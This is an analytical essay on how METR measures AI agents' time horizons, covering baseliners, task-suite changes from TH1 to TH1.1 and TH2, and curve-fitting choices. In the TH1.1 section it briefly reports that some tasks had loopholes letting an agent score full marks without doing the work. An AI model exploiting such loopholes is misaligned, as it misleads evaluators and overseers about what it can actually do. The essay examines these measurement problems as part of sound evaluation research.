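If both trends continue exponentially, the human-relative horizon will reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon will reach it in November 2030. These dates are consistent with counting a month as about 720 calendar hours. With METR's count of 167 working hours, they would be about four and 14 months earlier, respectively. The author argues that a 50% threshold makes little sense for tasks this long, since on the human curve METR's baseliners would have only a 3% chance of completing a one-month task (about 7% if a month is 167 hours).

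The author also expects the human-relative horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because it becomes infinite when the agents' slope matches the human one. To test this, the author compares an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The comparison uses Akaike weights, which add up to 1 across the curves and penalise extra parameters. The hyperbola got a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon but only 0.45 for the 50% horizon. The test leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author warns that the weights depend heavily on which AI models are included.

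### 444 billion minutes

The author later added METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 to the post. The model's 50% horizon was 289 minutes. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, up from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5's slope of 0.40 was almost the same as the humans', so the curves barely converge. The author warned against reading much into the human-relative figure, because when the slopes are this close, a tiny error in either one changes it enormously, and both curves are close to zero at such task lengths.

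A commenter objected that no one could cite evidence that Claude was already a "supercoder", a term from the AI 2027 forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, so either the parameters or the whole model had to be wrong. The commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's horizon was due to surprisingly poor results on some much shorter tasks, and expected growth to stay exponential until the last few doublings.

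The author replied that the post had made no such claim about Claude. The author said Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's existing baselines, but those came from poorly motivated people, so this did not make it better than well-motivated software engineers. The author thought the episode mainly showed the need for better baselines.

The commenter's suspicion about short tasks points to a real weakness of the measure, because an agent can raise its human-relative horizon partly by failing more easy tasks. The author agrees that Opus 4.5 was slightly worse than earlier models on the shortest tasks and that nearly all of its jump came from the flatter slope. With the same 289-minute horizon but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope of 0.58, it would have succeeded at 94% of 10-minute tasks instead of 87%, and the crossing point would have been about 41 hours. However, the flatter curve also predicts more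 successes on tasks longer than five hours.

Random errors in task lengths also flatten the curves, as METR's noise correction for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. If only the model's curve were corrected, the length at which it crosses the human curve would fall from one with no practical meaning to about 400 hours. Correcting the human curve would make it steeper too, by an unknown amount, so the 400-hour figure is only an illustration.

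The two also disagreed about whether agents' slopes were changing. The commenter divided each model's 50% horizon by its 80% horizon, a ratio that is larger for flatter curves. For OpenAI's models it fluctuated between about 3.5 and 6.8, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 5.4, while for Opus 4.5 it was 10.6. The author's regression on METR's slope values found a significant flattening for OpenAI's models (p about 0.04), but across all companies the trend was significant only when Opus 4.5 was included. Much of the evidence that agents were converging on the human slope therefore comes from a single model.

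### Why the human curve is so flat

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, and noted that people do much better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. A person with a 98-minute horizon and a constant failure rate would succeed at about 0.1% of 16-hour tasks, but METR's human curve is flatter and gives 22%. Ord thought that a real difference in how people and agents handle longer tasks would be an important result, because it might reveal an inefficiency in current AI.

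According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton later fitted Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and smaller if it declines during the task. Hamilton found a shape of about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, and Ord abandoned the idea of a constant rate for agents. But the paper warns that such curves confuse changes in the risk of failure during a task with differences between tasks, because averaging steep curves with different horizons produces a flat one.

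People also differ from one another, and METR's human curve pools attempts from many of them. For example, half of the attempts could come from people with a 20-minute horizon, who give up early or lack the background, and half from people with an eight-hour horizon. If both groups had GPT-5's slope of 0.58, the pooled 50% horizon would be 98 minutes, and the pooled success rate would be 80% at 10 minutes and 20% at 16 hours. METR's human curve gives 78% and 22% at those lengths. So the baseliners' flat curve need not mean that individual people's success rates fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer.

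Whether an agent beats the human baseline therefore depends on which people are in it. GPT-5 outperforms the pooled curve on tasks of up to four and a half hours, but it would trail the eight-hour group at every length. METR dismisses the human horizon because many failures came from people who gave up or were unsuited to the task. That is also a reason to distrust the human slope, on which the human-relative horizon depends even more.

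### Stronger baseliners

The post's author tested this by assuming that people would succeed at 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks, instead of 22%, and still succeed at about 93% of one-minute tasks. The table shows the fitted curves for the 50% assumption.

| Task length | METR's baseliners | Baseliners with 50% at 16 hours | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 84% | 90% | 87% |
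| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 63% | 39% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 16% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 beats METR's baseliners in every row, but it beats the stronger baseliners only on short tasks. Its human-relative horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes against the stronger group, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 ranks lower because it is less reliable on short tasks, where the stronger human curve crosses both models' curves.

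The projected date on which agents overtake people at every task length moves much less. The hyperbolic fit, made before the Opus 4.5 results, gives 2 September 2026 for METR's baseliners and 28 December 2026 for the stronger ones. After Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with the existing baselines, the author described the shift in the comments as one from early to late 2026.

The growth rate is more sensitive. If agents' slopes stay constant, t* grows in proportion to h raised to the power β / (β − β_H), and this exponent plays the same role as b in the formula for length-dependent errors. The human horizon h_H affects only the level of t*, so the growth rate depends on the human curve only through its slope β_H. A flatter human curve brings the doubling time closer to METR's. The third column below shows the result for the 6.8-month trend, assuming agents keep GPT-5's slope of 0.58.

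| Human success at 16 hours | Human slope | Doubling time at a constant agent slope | Date from the hyperbolic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's baseliners) | 0.39 | 2.3 months | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 3.8 months | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 5.4 months | 16 April 2027 |
| Same success rate at every length | 0 | 6.8 months | – |

METR's 50% horizon belongs in the last row because it equals the human-relative horizon when people succeed at half of the tasks of every length.

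The stability of the dates is weak evidence, because it comes largely from the shape of the hyperbola. To match the baseliners in the second row at every length, an agent would need a curve so flat that its 50% horizon was about 42 times its 80% horizon, whereas Opus 4.5's ratio was 10.6. When the author extrapolated the agents' slopes directly, the agents didn't reach even the existing baseliners' slope until about 2029, though with large error bounds.

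The 22% at 16 hours is also mostly an extrapolation, because METR has human times for few of its longest tasks. Raising that success rate from 22% to 50% lengthens the doubling time in the table by about two thirds, a far larger change than any ErnestScribbler found by varying the task lengths.

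## Which tasks are in the suite

An agent's measured time horizon would depend on the mix of tasks in the suite even if the human times were perfect. An agent may always solve one task that takes people two hours and never solve another that takes them just as long, so its horizon will be longer if the suite has more tasks like the first. The mix also changes the growth rate if the long tasks are easier or harder for agents, relative to human time, than the short ones.

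### Equal human times, unequal difficulty

Among tasks that take humans the same time, an agent may consistently succeed at some and fail at others. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result. If an agent's chance of success depended only on the task's length, as METR's curve assumes, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

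The success curve can include this as an extra term d for each task:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t − d))

A task with d = 0 is as hard for agents as tasks of its length usually are, and a task with d = log 2 is as hard as a typical task twice as long. If all the tasks in one suite had d = 0 and all the tasks in a second suite had d = log 2, every agent's horizon would be half as long on the second suite, even if the human times for both were correct. Like a constant-factor error in human times, this would leave the doubling time unchanged. If d instead rose with task length in the second suite, horizons would appear to grow more slowly there, and more accurate human times would not remove the difference.

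Tasks that agents never solve have a similar effect. If they make up a quarter of the suite at every length, an agent's overall success rate is 50% at the task length where it solves two thirds of the other tasks. With a typical slope of 0.86, its measured horizon is then 2.2 times shorter than it would be without them. If the suite had no such tasks at 10 minutes but they made up a quarter of its tasks at five hours, the same progress from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 would give a measured doubling time of about 142 days instead of 109.

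Success rates differ a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. The three groups were not matched for length, so differences in length may explain part of the gap.

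### Leaving out groups of tasks

The simplest way to test how the choice of tasks affects the trend is to remove some tasks and fit the trend again. Without the SWAA tasks, the trend for 2023 to 2025 is about 20% faster than the full trend since 2019 (a doubling time of 172 days instead of 207). But removing those tasks also removes the models before GPT-4, and recent models' horizons hardly depend on SWAA, so most of the 20% probably comes from fitting a later period rather than from the missing tasks.

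Any filter by length has the same problem, because fitting a curve requires tasks on both sides of an agent's horizon. If only tasks under an hour remained, the horizons of OpenAI's o3 and all later leading models would be longer than the longest task. If only tasks over a minute remained, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail every task. So no single range of lengths can be used to check the whole trend since 2019.

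Difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a doubling of the time horizon within that range reflects little added difficulty. For several systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve therefore gave estimates outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Filtering by source matters most at the long end, where a result can depend on RE-Bench's handful of machine-learning tasks.

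### Messier tasks

Witkin quotes the 2025 paper's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. Agents never have to cooperate or compete with anyone, few tasks limit the resources they can use, and few penalize a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues compared the messier and tidier tasks in the suite to test how much tidiness helps the models. They scored lower on the messier tasks, but the trend over time was similar. In the formula, messiness seems to add about the same d at every stage of progress, which lowers the models' time horizons without slowing their growth.

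This is good evidence about the range of messiness in the suite, but weaker evidence about work outside that range, since even the messiest task has instructions, a scoring program and a clear end. No task in TH1 resembles handling a vague request from a colleague and finding out a week later whether the answer was useful.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the growth rates differ too. After he adjusted internal OpenAI data for ambiguous requests and broken tools, agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes. Forecasts based on METR's horizons were 33 times as long, and they grew much faster than OpenAI's figure from June to October 2026.

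Much of the gap in level may be unrelated to messiness. Naam notes that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmer METR has in mind, which would leave a factor of about three. The slower growth is a more serious challenge because a constant factor can't explain it. But his comparison covers only four months, and its benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability index, not horizons METR measured over the same months. The comparison is clearer evidence against the forecasts than against METR's past growth rates.

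### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which gave a direct test of how much the choice of tasks matters. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had been left out of the 2025 paper, but had since passed METR's quality checks. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent get full marks without doing the work.

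Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 155 were already in TH1, and 102 of those are unchanged. The number of HCAST tasks rose from 97 to 157, while the number of RE-Bench tasks fell to five.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon on TH1. Seven of them show the pattern:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
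| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

(METR's values for some models on TH1 changed slightly between publications, which is why o3 is at 94 minutes here and at 110 in the 2025 paper.)

Estimated time horizons fell for the weaker models and rose for the stronger ones. TH1.1 thus seems harder than TH1 for agents on tasks that take humans a few minutes and easier on tasks that take a few hours. A difference that varies with task length changes the doubling time. The confidence intervals became narrower at the top. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate.

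METR also switched the software that runs the agents from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran several models on both, and three of them on all four combinations of tasks and software. The last row of the table gives the number of doublings between GPT-4o and o3, calculated from METR's horizons.

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
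|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Doublings, GPT-4o to o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The new tasks add about 0.9 doublings with either software, while the new software adds only about 0.3 with either set of tasks, so the tasks account for about three quarters of the extra doublings. Because the two models came out about 11 months apart, the doubling time between them falls from roughly 100 days in the first column to 74 in the last. This comparison uses only one pair of models and rounded horizons, but it supports METR's view that the software had a relatively small effect. However, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which METR takes as a sign that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

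Over the longer periods, the effect on the trend depends on the starting point:

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress among models since 2023 as 20% more rapid. The doubling time is 21% shorter, so the growth rate is 26% higher. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, because TH1.1 has 11 models that led the field when they came out and TH1 has 17.

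The identical figures since 2019 are only limited evidence that the change of tasks had little effect, because both trends start from the same three TH1 horizons. Between those points and the newest models, the change made the trend line less straight. Measured from endpoint to endpoint, the doubling time between GPT-2 and the first GPT-4 rose from about 6.7 months to 7.3, while the doubling time between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 5.6 months to 4.9. The change of tasks therefore moved some of the growth from the early years to the later ones and left the total nearly the same.

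METR concludes that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and that the new tasks, which it selected without a rigid rule, probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR notes that this is a weak test. The interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Two thirds of TH1.1 came from TH1, so the estimate should move less than it would with a complete replacement.

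The long tasks in TH1.1 may be relatively easy for AI, or their human times may be too long. Either would raise the horizons of strong models, and the data can't show which is true because most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths. A task recorded at 12 hours that agents often solve may be a real 12-hour task that is relatively easy for them, or a five-hour task with a poor estimate. Better baselines would therefore also help show how much the choice of tasks affects measured horizons.

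### A few tasks can move a horizon

TH1.1 has 162 tasks longer than SWAA's, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. That is about 15 tasks per doubling of length, and many belong to the same families. TH1 had fewer than ten per doubling.

On TH1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The online post *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were only six such tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden text. AI companies were cautious about cyber skills in early 2025, so the post suggests that Claude probably failed more because Anthropic held back on these skills than because the model generally lacked ability. A company could then raise its models' measured horizons by training on such contests, whose descriptions are public.

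Chance could explain the zero. With a horizon of 56 minutes and a typical slope, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should succeed at about 27% of three-hour tasks. If it either always solved a task or always failed it, there would be a 15% chance that it failed all six. The author's suspicion may still be right, but six tasks are too few to establish much either way. The point about training is stronger. A company that trained hard on one type of task could lengthen its model's horizon without improving the model as much on other tasks, and if all the leading companies did so at about the same time, the trend would steepen.

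How far a few tasks move the horizon depends on the slope of the agent's curve. Suppose an agent's success rate near its horizon rises from 50% to 55%, or by about one and a half tasks out of 31 long ones, and its slope stays the same. At the typical slope of 0.86, its horizon would grow by 26%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve, with a slope of about 0.6, so its horizon would grow by 40%.

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 have public descriptions and solutions, which models might have seen in training. These are one SWAA task, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards, though many recent models' 80% horizons fell by more. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

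Almost all of the drop came from four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor:

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Write a program that solves Rust problems with GPT-3.5 | 25% | 100% |
| Derive a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

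Together these gains amount to nearly three more solved tasks out of the 31 long ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate because RE-Bench tasks involve optimising some measure, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general.

If that is right, the lower figure is not a cleaner measurement, because it leaves out a type of work at which the model excels. Removing the public tasks also removes RE-Bench entirely, so the human times for the longest tasks are then almost all researchers' estimates. The higher figure is also flawed, since five problems from one field strongly affect the model's measured horizon for software work in general. METR concludes that small numbers of tasks can have a large effect.

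The drop is 0.74 doublings. If GPT-4o's horizon stayed the same, the drop would lengthen the doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 from about 2.9 months to 3.2. It would lengthen the doubling time from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 from 3 months to nearly 5. Correcting for noise in the lengths of long tasks had an effect of about the same size, but one can't simply add the two effects, because both act on the same few tasks.

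Lee explains why the uncertainty from the choice of tasks grows as models improve. METR places a model's ability between the easy tasks it can solve and the hard ones it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so it left few failures from which to estimate the upper limit precisely.

METR (2026) estimated in a January note that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than TH1.1 contains in total. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

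### Longer tasks and TH2

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated and called for longer tasks. TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026, added them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

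Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The press has also reported that the time horizon of the leading models keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they allow a rough comparison with TH1.1.

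On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Seven months of growth at that suite's doubling time of 89 days would take the leading model to about 62 hours, or to 37 hours if we start from the private-tasks figure of 7 hours 11 minutes. If a working week is 40 hours, TH2's level lies between these two values, near the lower one. The levels on the two suites would then differ by at most a factor of 1.6, which is no more than METR's usual uncertainty from the choice of tasks. This assumes that GPT-6 Astra is on the trend line. If it is well above or below the line, the suites would look closer together or further apart than they are.

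The doubling times agree less well. A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is growth about a fifth slower than TH1.1's 89 days for models since 2024. The two figures may cover different periods, and METR calculated the 89 days before it corrected a fitting error that had inflated the strongest models' horizons. Correcting it would add perhaps five days. Both figures are still far from the seven months of the original 2025 trend. (Newsroom America gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which matches later readings of the recent trend and not the 2025 paper's result.)

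Human times are harder to get for such tasks. Suppose METR wanted three successful baselines for a 40-hour task and half of the attempts succeeded. It would need six attempts, or 240 hours of work, which would cost $12,000 to $24,000 at METR's earlier rates, before bonuses. Ten such tasks would cost $120,000 to $240,000, compared with the $150,000 METR had spent on all baselining by 2025. Estimates are far cheaper, but any bias they share would mainly affect the newest models' horizons.

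The relation between human time and difficulty may also change at these lengths. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the roughly linear pattern of the existing ones. If difficulty rises slowly beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons will jump from days to weeks with little real improvement in agents. If it rises steeply, horizons will stall while agents keep improving. In its January note, METR had raised the related problem that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Since nobody has defined exactly which population of tasks the suite represents, reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends.

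The most direct check would be to compare the same models on both suites, using task lengths that both cover well (about 1 to 16 hours). If the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were all a third shorter on TH2 than on TH1.1, the change of suite would have lowered the measured horizons without affecting their growth rate. If only Opus 4.6 had a shorter horizon on TH2, some of the rapid growth on TH1.1 would have come from that suite's long tasks.

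Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that they had models design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's researchers scored these and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Tasks like these fit badly on a scale of human time, because an agent that never produces a useful evaluation has no task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a suite included such tasks at every length, they would lower all horizons by a similar factor. If it included them mainly among the longest tasks, where open-ended work is more common, they would slow the measured growth, even if agents were improving as fast as before on tasks that a program can score.

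## Fitting the success curve and the trend line

Once every task has a length, METR fits a success curve for each agent and then a trend line through the agents' horizons. Both fits affect how much the human times matter. A small change to the curves can change the newest models' horizons by hours, and the choice of which years to include in the trend line can more than halve the doubling time.

### A penalty on steep curves

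Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not search for the success curve that best fitted an agent's results. It searched for the values of h and β that gave the highest value of

C · (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how probable the agent's successes and failures are under a given curve. The second term is a regularisation penalty, used to keep a model from fitting noise, and here it penalised steep curves. With C set to 10, the penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which METR later called a modelling mistake. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, so the penalty no longer has any practical effect.

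Flattening the success curve moves the horizons of strong and weak agents in opposite directions. Suppose one agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks, another solves 20%, and both curves have a slope of 1. The first agent's 50% horizon is then 4 hours and the second's is 15 minutes. If the slope drops to 0.9 and the curves still pass through 80% and 20% at one hour, the first horizon rises to 4.7 hours and the second falls to 13 minutes. The gap between them grows from 4 doublings to 4.4, though no human time or test result has changed. In the formula for length-dependent errors, this has the same effect as a b of 1.11.

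The real error followed this pattern. According to METR, the penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, and it affected the models in between less. Fixing the error cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is 0.32 doublings, or about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time. The penalty had also lowered 80% horizons in general, and those of earlier models more.

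### Rare failures on easy tasks

Even without the penalty, METR's curve is very sensitive to failures on tasks that an agent should find trivial. A logistic curve gets close to 100% quickly as tasks become shorter, but agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. A single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 when the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 0.69 when it predicts 50%. So one failure on a trivial task counts as much in the fit as ten failures near the agent's horizon, and the best-fitting curve becomes flatter to make that failure less improbable. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a strong model, few results on much longer tasks can correct this, because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

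METR showed the size of the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict, with slopes calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons.

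| Task length | Real results (slope about 0.6) | No failures under 15 minutes (slope about 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 98% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two fits differ only in the results they use for short tasks, but their curves are furthest apart at 30 hours. The 12-hour horizon therefore depends partly on how Opus 4.6 did on tasks that take people a few minutes.

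Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, so the change affects the growth rate at the recent end of the series. Calculated from the endpoints alone, the doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 would rise from 2.9 months to 3.1. If GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, as in METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 would rise from about 3.4 months to 4.5.

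Some of these failures may reflect the random errors in human times that METR tried to correct for with SIMEX. If a long task is recorded as a short one, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task.

### Other curves for the same results

METR fitted eleven alternatives to the standard curve. Some have thicker tails, so they give failures on easy tasks a higher probability. Ten units to the easy side of its midpoint, a logistic curve predicts 99.995% success, while the Cauchy curve, the thickest-tailed alternative, predicts about 97%. Others minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates, which limits the influence of any single failure. The simplest is a rolling average of the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

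For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of about 2. The standard curve was near one end of each range. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These changes are generally within METR's wide confidence intervals. They were smaller for most other models, so they mainly affect the latest point on the trend line.

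METR used cross-validation to see which curve predicts best. For each agent, it left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and compared the predictions with the left-out results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent did best on both measures of error. METR had first tried pulling each agent's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger. Estimating a separate slope for each agent seems to add more noise than information.

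With a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. The ratio of 5.2 is back in the range of earlier models. A shared slope would also remove the apparent flattening of agents' curves, which was part of why the human-relative horizon grew so fast.

Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting the curve to graded scores instead of passes and failures, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two. They think this makes better use of the RE-Bench results but overstates recent models' horizons, because on most tasks reaching an average score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time. Using graded scores probably also overstates growth, because long tasks more often have them. If it doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and left GPT-2's unchanged, there would be about 11.7 doublings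 between them instead of 10.7, and measured growth would be 9% faster.

### The 80% horizon

One can calculate the horizon for any success rate from the fitted curve. For 80% it is

h₈₀ = h · 4^(−1/β)

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. The 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon when the slope is 1, and six times as long when the slope is 0.77. If all models have the same slope, this ratio is the same for all of them, so requiring more reliability lowers the horizons without changing their doubling time.

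On TH1, this was nearly true. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, but the doubling times were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days. Over the six years from GPT-2 to o3, the three-day difference amounts to 0.16 doublings, so the ratio between the two trend lines fell by about a tenth.

Opus 4.6 departs from this pattern, because its 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon under METR's standard curve. If GPT-4o's ratio was five, the 80% horizon doubled 6.2 times between these two models, or once every 3.4 months, while the 50% horizon doubled 7.2 times, or once every 2.9 months. A shared slope would make the two doubling times equal, so the evidence that reliability has lagged behind recently comes partly from letting each agent have its own slope.

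Another way to require reliability is to ask for several successes in a row. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. Here too, the stricter requirement shortened the horizon by a similar factor on both suites, averaging 2.33 on TH1 and 2.39 on TH1.1 over the models. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, the factor would be about seven at the typical slope. It is smaller because agents tend to solve a given task in every run or in none.

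The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's results with a model that gives every task its own difficulty, and distinguished two horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, while the marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length.

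Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1.5 on tasks of average difficulty. At every length, half the tasks are as hard for it as average tasks five times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks five times shorter. The agent's 80% horizon on tasks of average difficulty is 24 minutes, but its average success rate across the easier and harder tasks reaches 80% only at 9 minutes. The easier tasks can't make up for the harder ones because the agent's success rate on the easier tasks is already close to 100%. At the 50% level, the effects of the easier and harder tasks cancel, so both horizons are one hour.

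The gap was much larger in Moss's results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss's typical horizon was 21 minutes and his marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because its curve is fitted to the results on all tasks of a given length, easy and hard. Moss agreed that he was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but he also doubted that they were marginal. For a model that the researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, between Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes and his marginal horizon of 5 minutes.

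A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's from the same agent results. He suggested that human times explained part of the difference. Moss's model uses a single number for how far a task's difficulty departs from what its length predicts, and it includes tasks whose lengths are only estimates. Errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty, which makes the marginal horizon shorter. The statistician measured that spread only on tasks with human baselines. Nobody in the discussion had tested this explanation.

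Moss thought the choice of definition would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it only shifts the level. His results show a somewhat larger effect for exponential growth, where the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one. This 20-month gap corresponds to a factor of about 25 in the level.

### Converting human time into difficulty

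All these curves assume that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as the logarithm of human time rises. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, estimated the relation from the data in a paper of October 2026. Their first model replaces log t in METR's formula with a function f of the logarithm:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is an agent's ability, and β and f are the same for all agents. The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The steeper f is, the faster difficulty increases with task length. It is a spline, a smooth curve joined from several pieces, that never decreases. Its values are fixed at the shortest and longest tasks, and the agents' results determine its shape in between.

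Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value of f for its length. Tasks in the same family tend to be easy or hard together, and an agent's repeated runs at one task tend to have the same result. The model accounts for these similarities instead of using METR's rule for reducing the weight of large families.

Suppose that in the flat region between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty rises only a quarter as fast as elsewhere. The region contains 3.9 doublings, which would take 27 months at a steady seven months per doubling. Agents whose ability grew at a constant pace would cross it in about seven months. Their horizon would seem to surge and then slow down, even though they improved steadily.

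Nguyen and Fithian compared their models with the shared-slope curve by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both of their models had lower estimated error than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's original method on 11. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For individual agents, the uncertainty was usually too large to show a difference. All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, so the flat region barely changes the horizons of recent agents.

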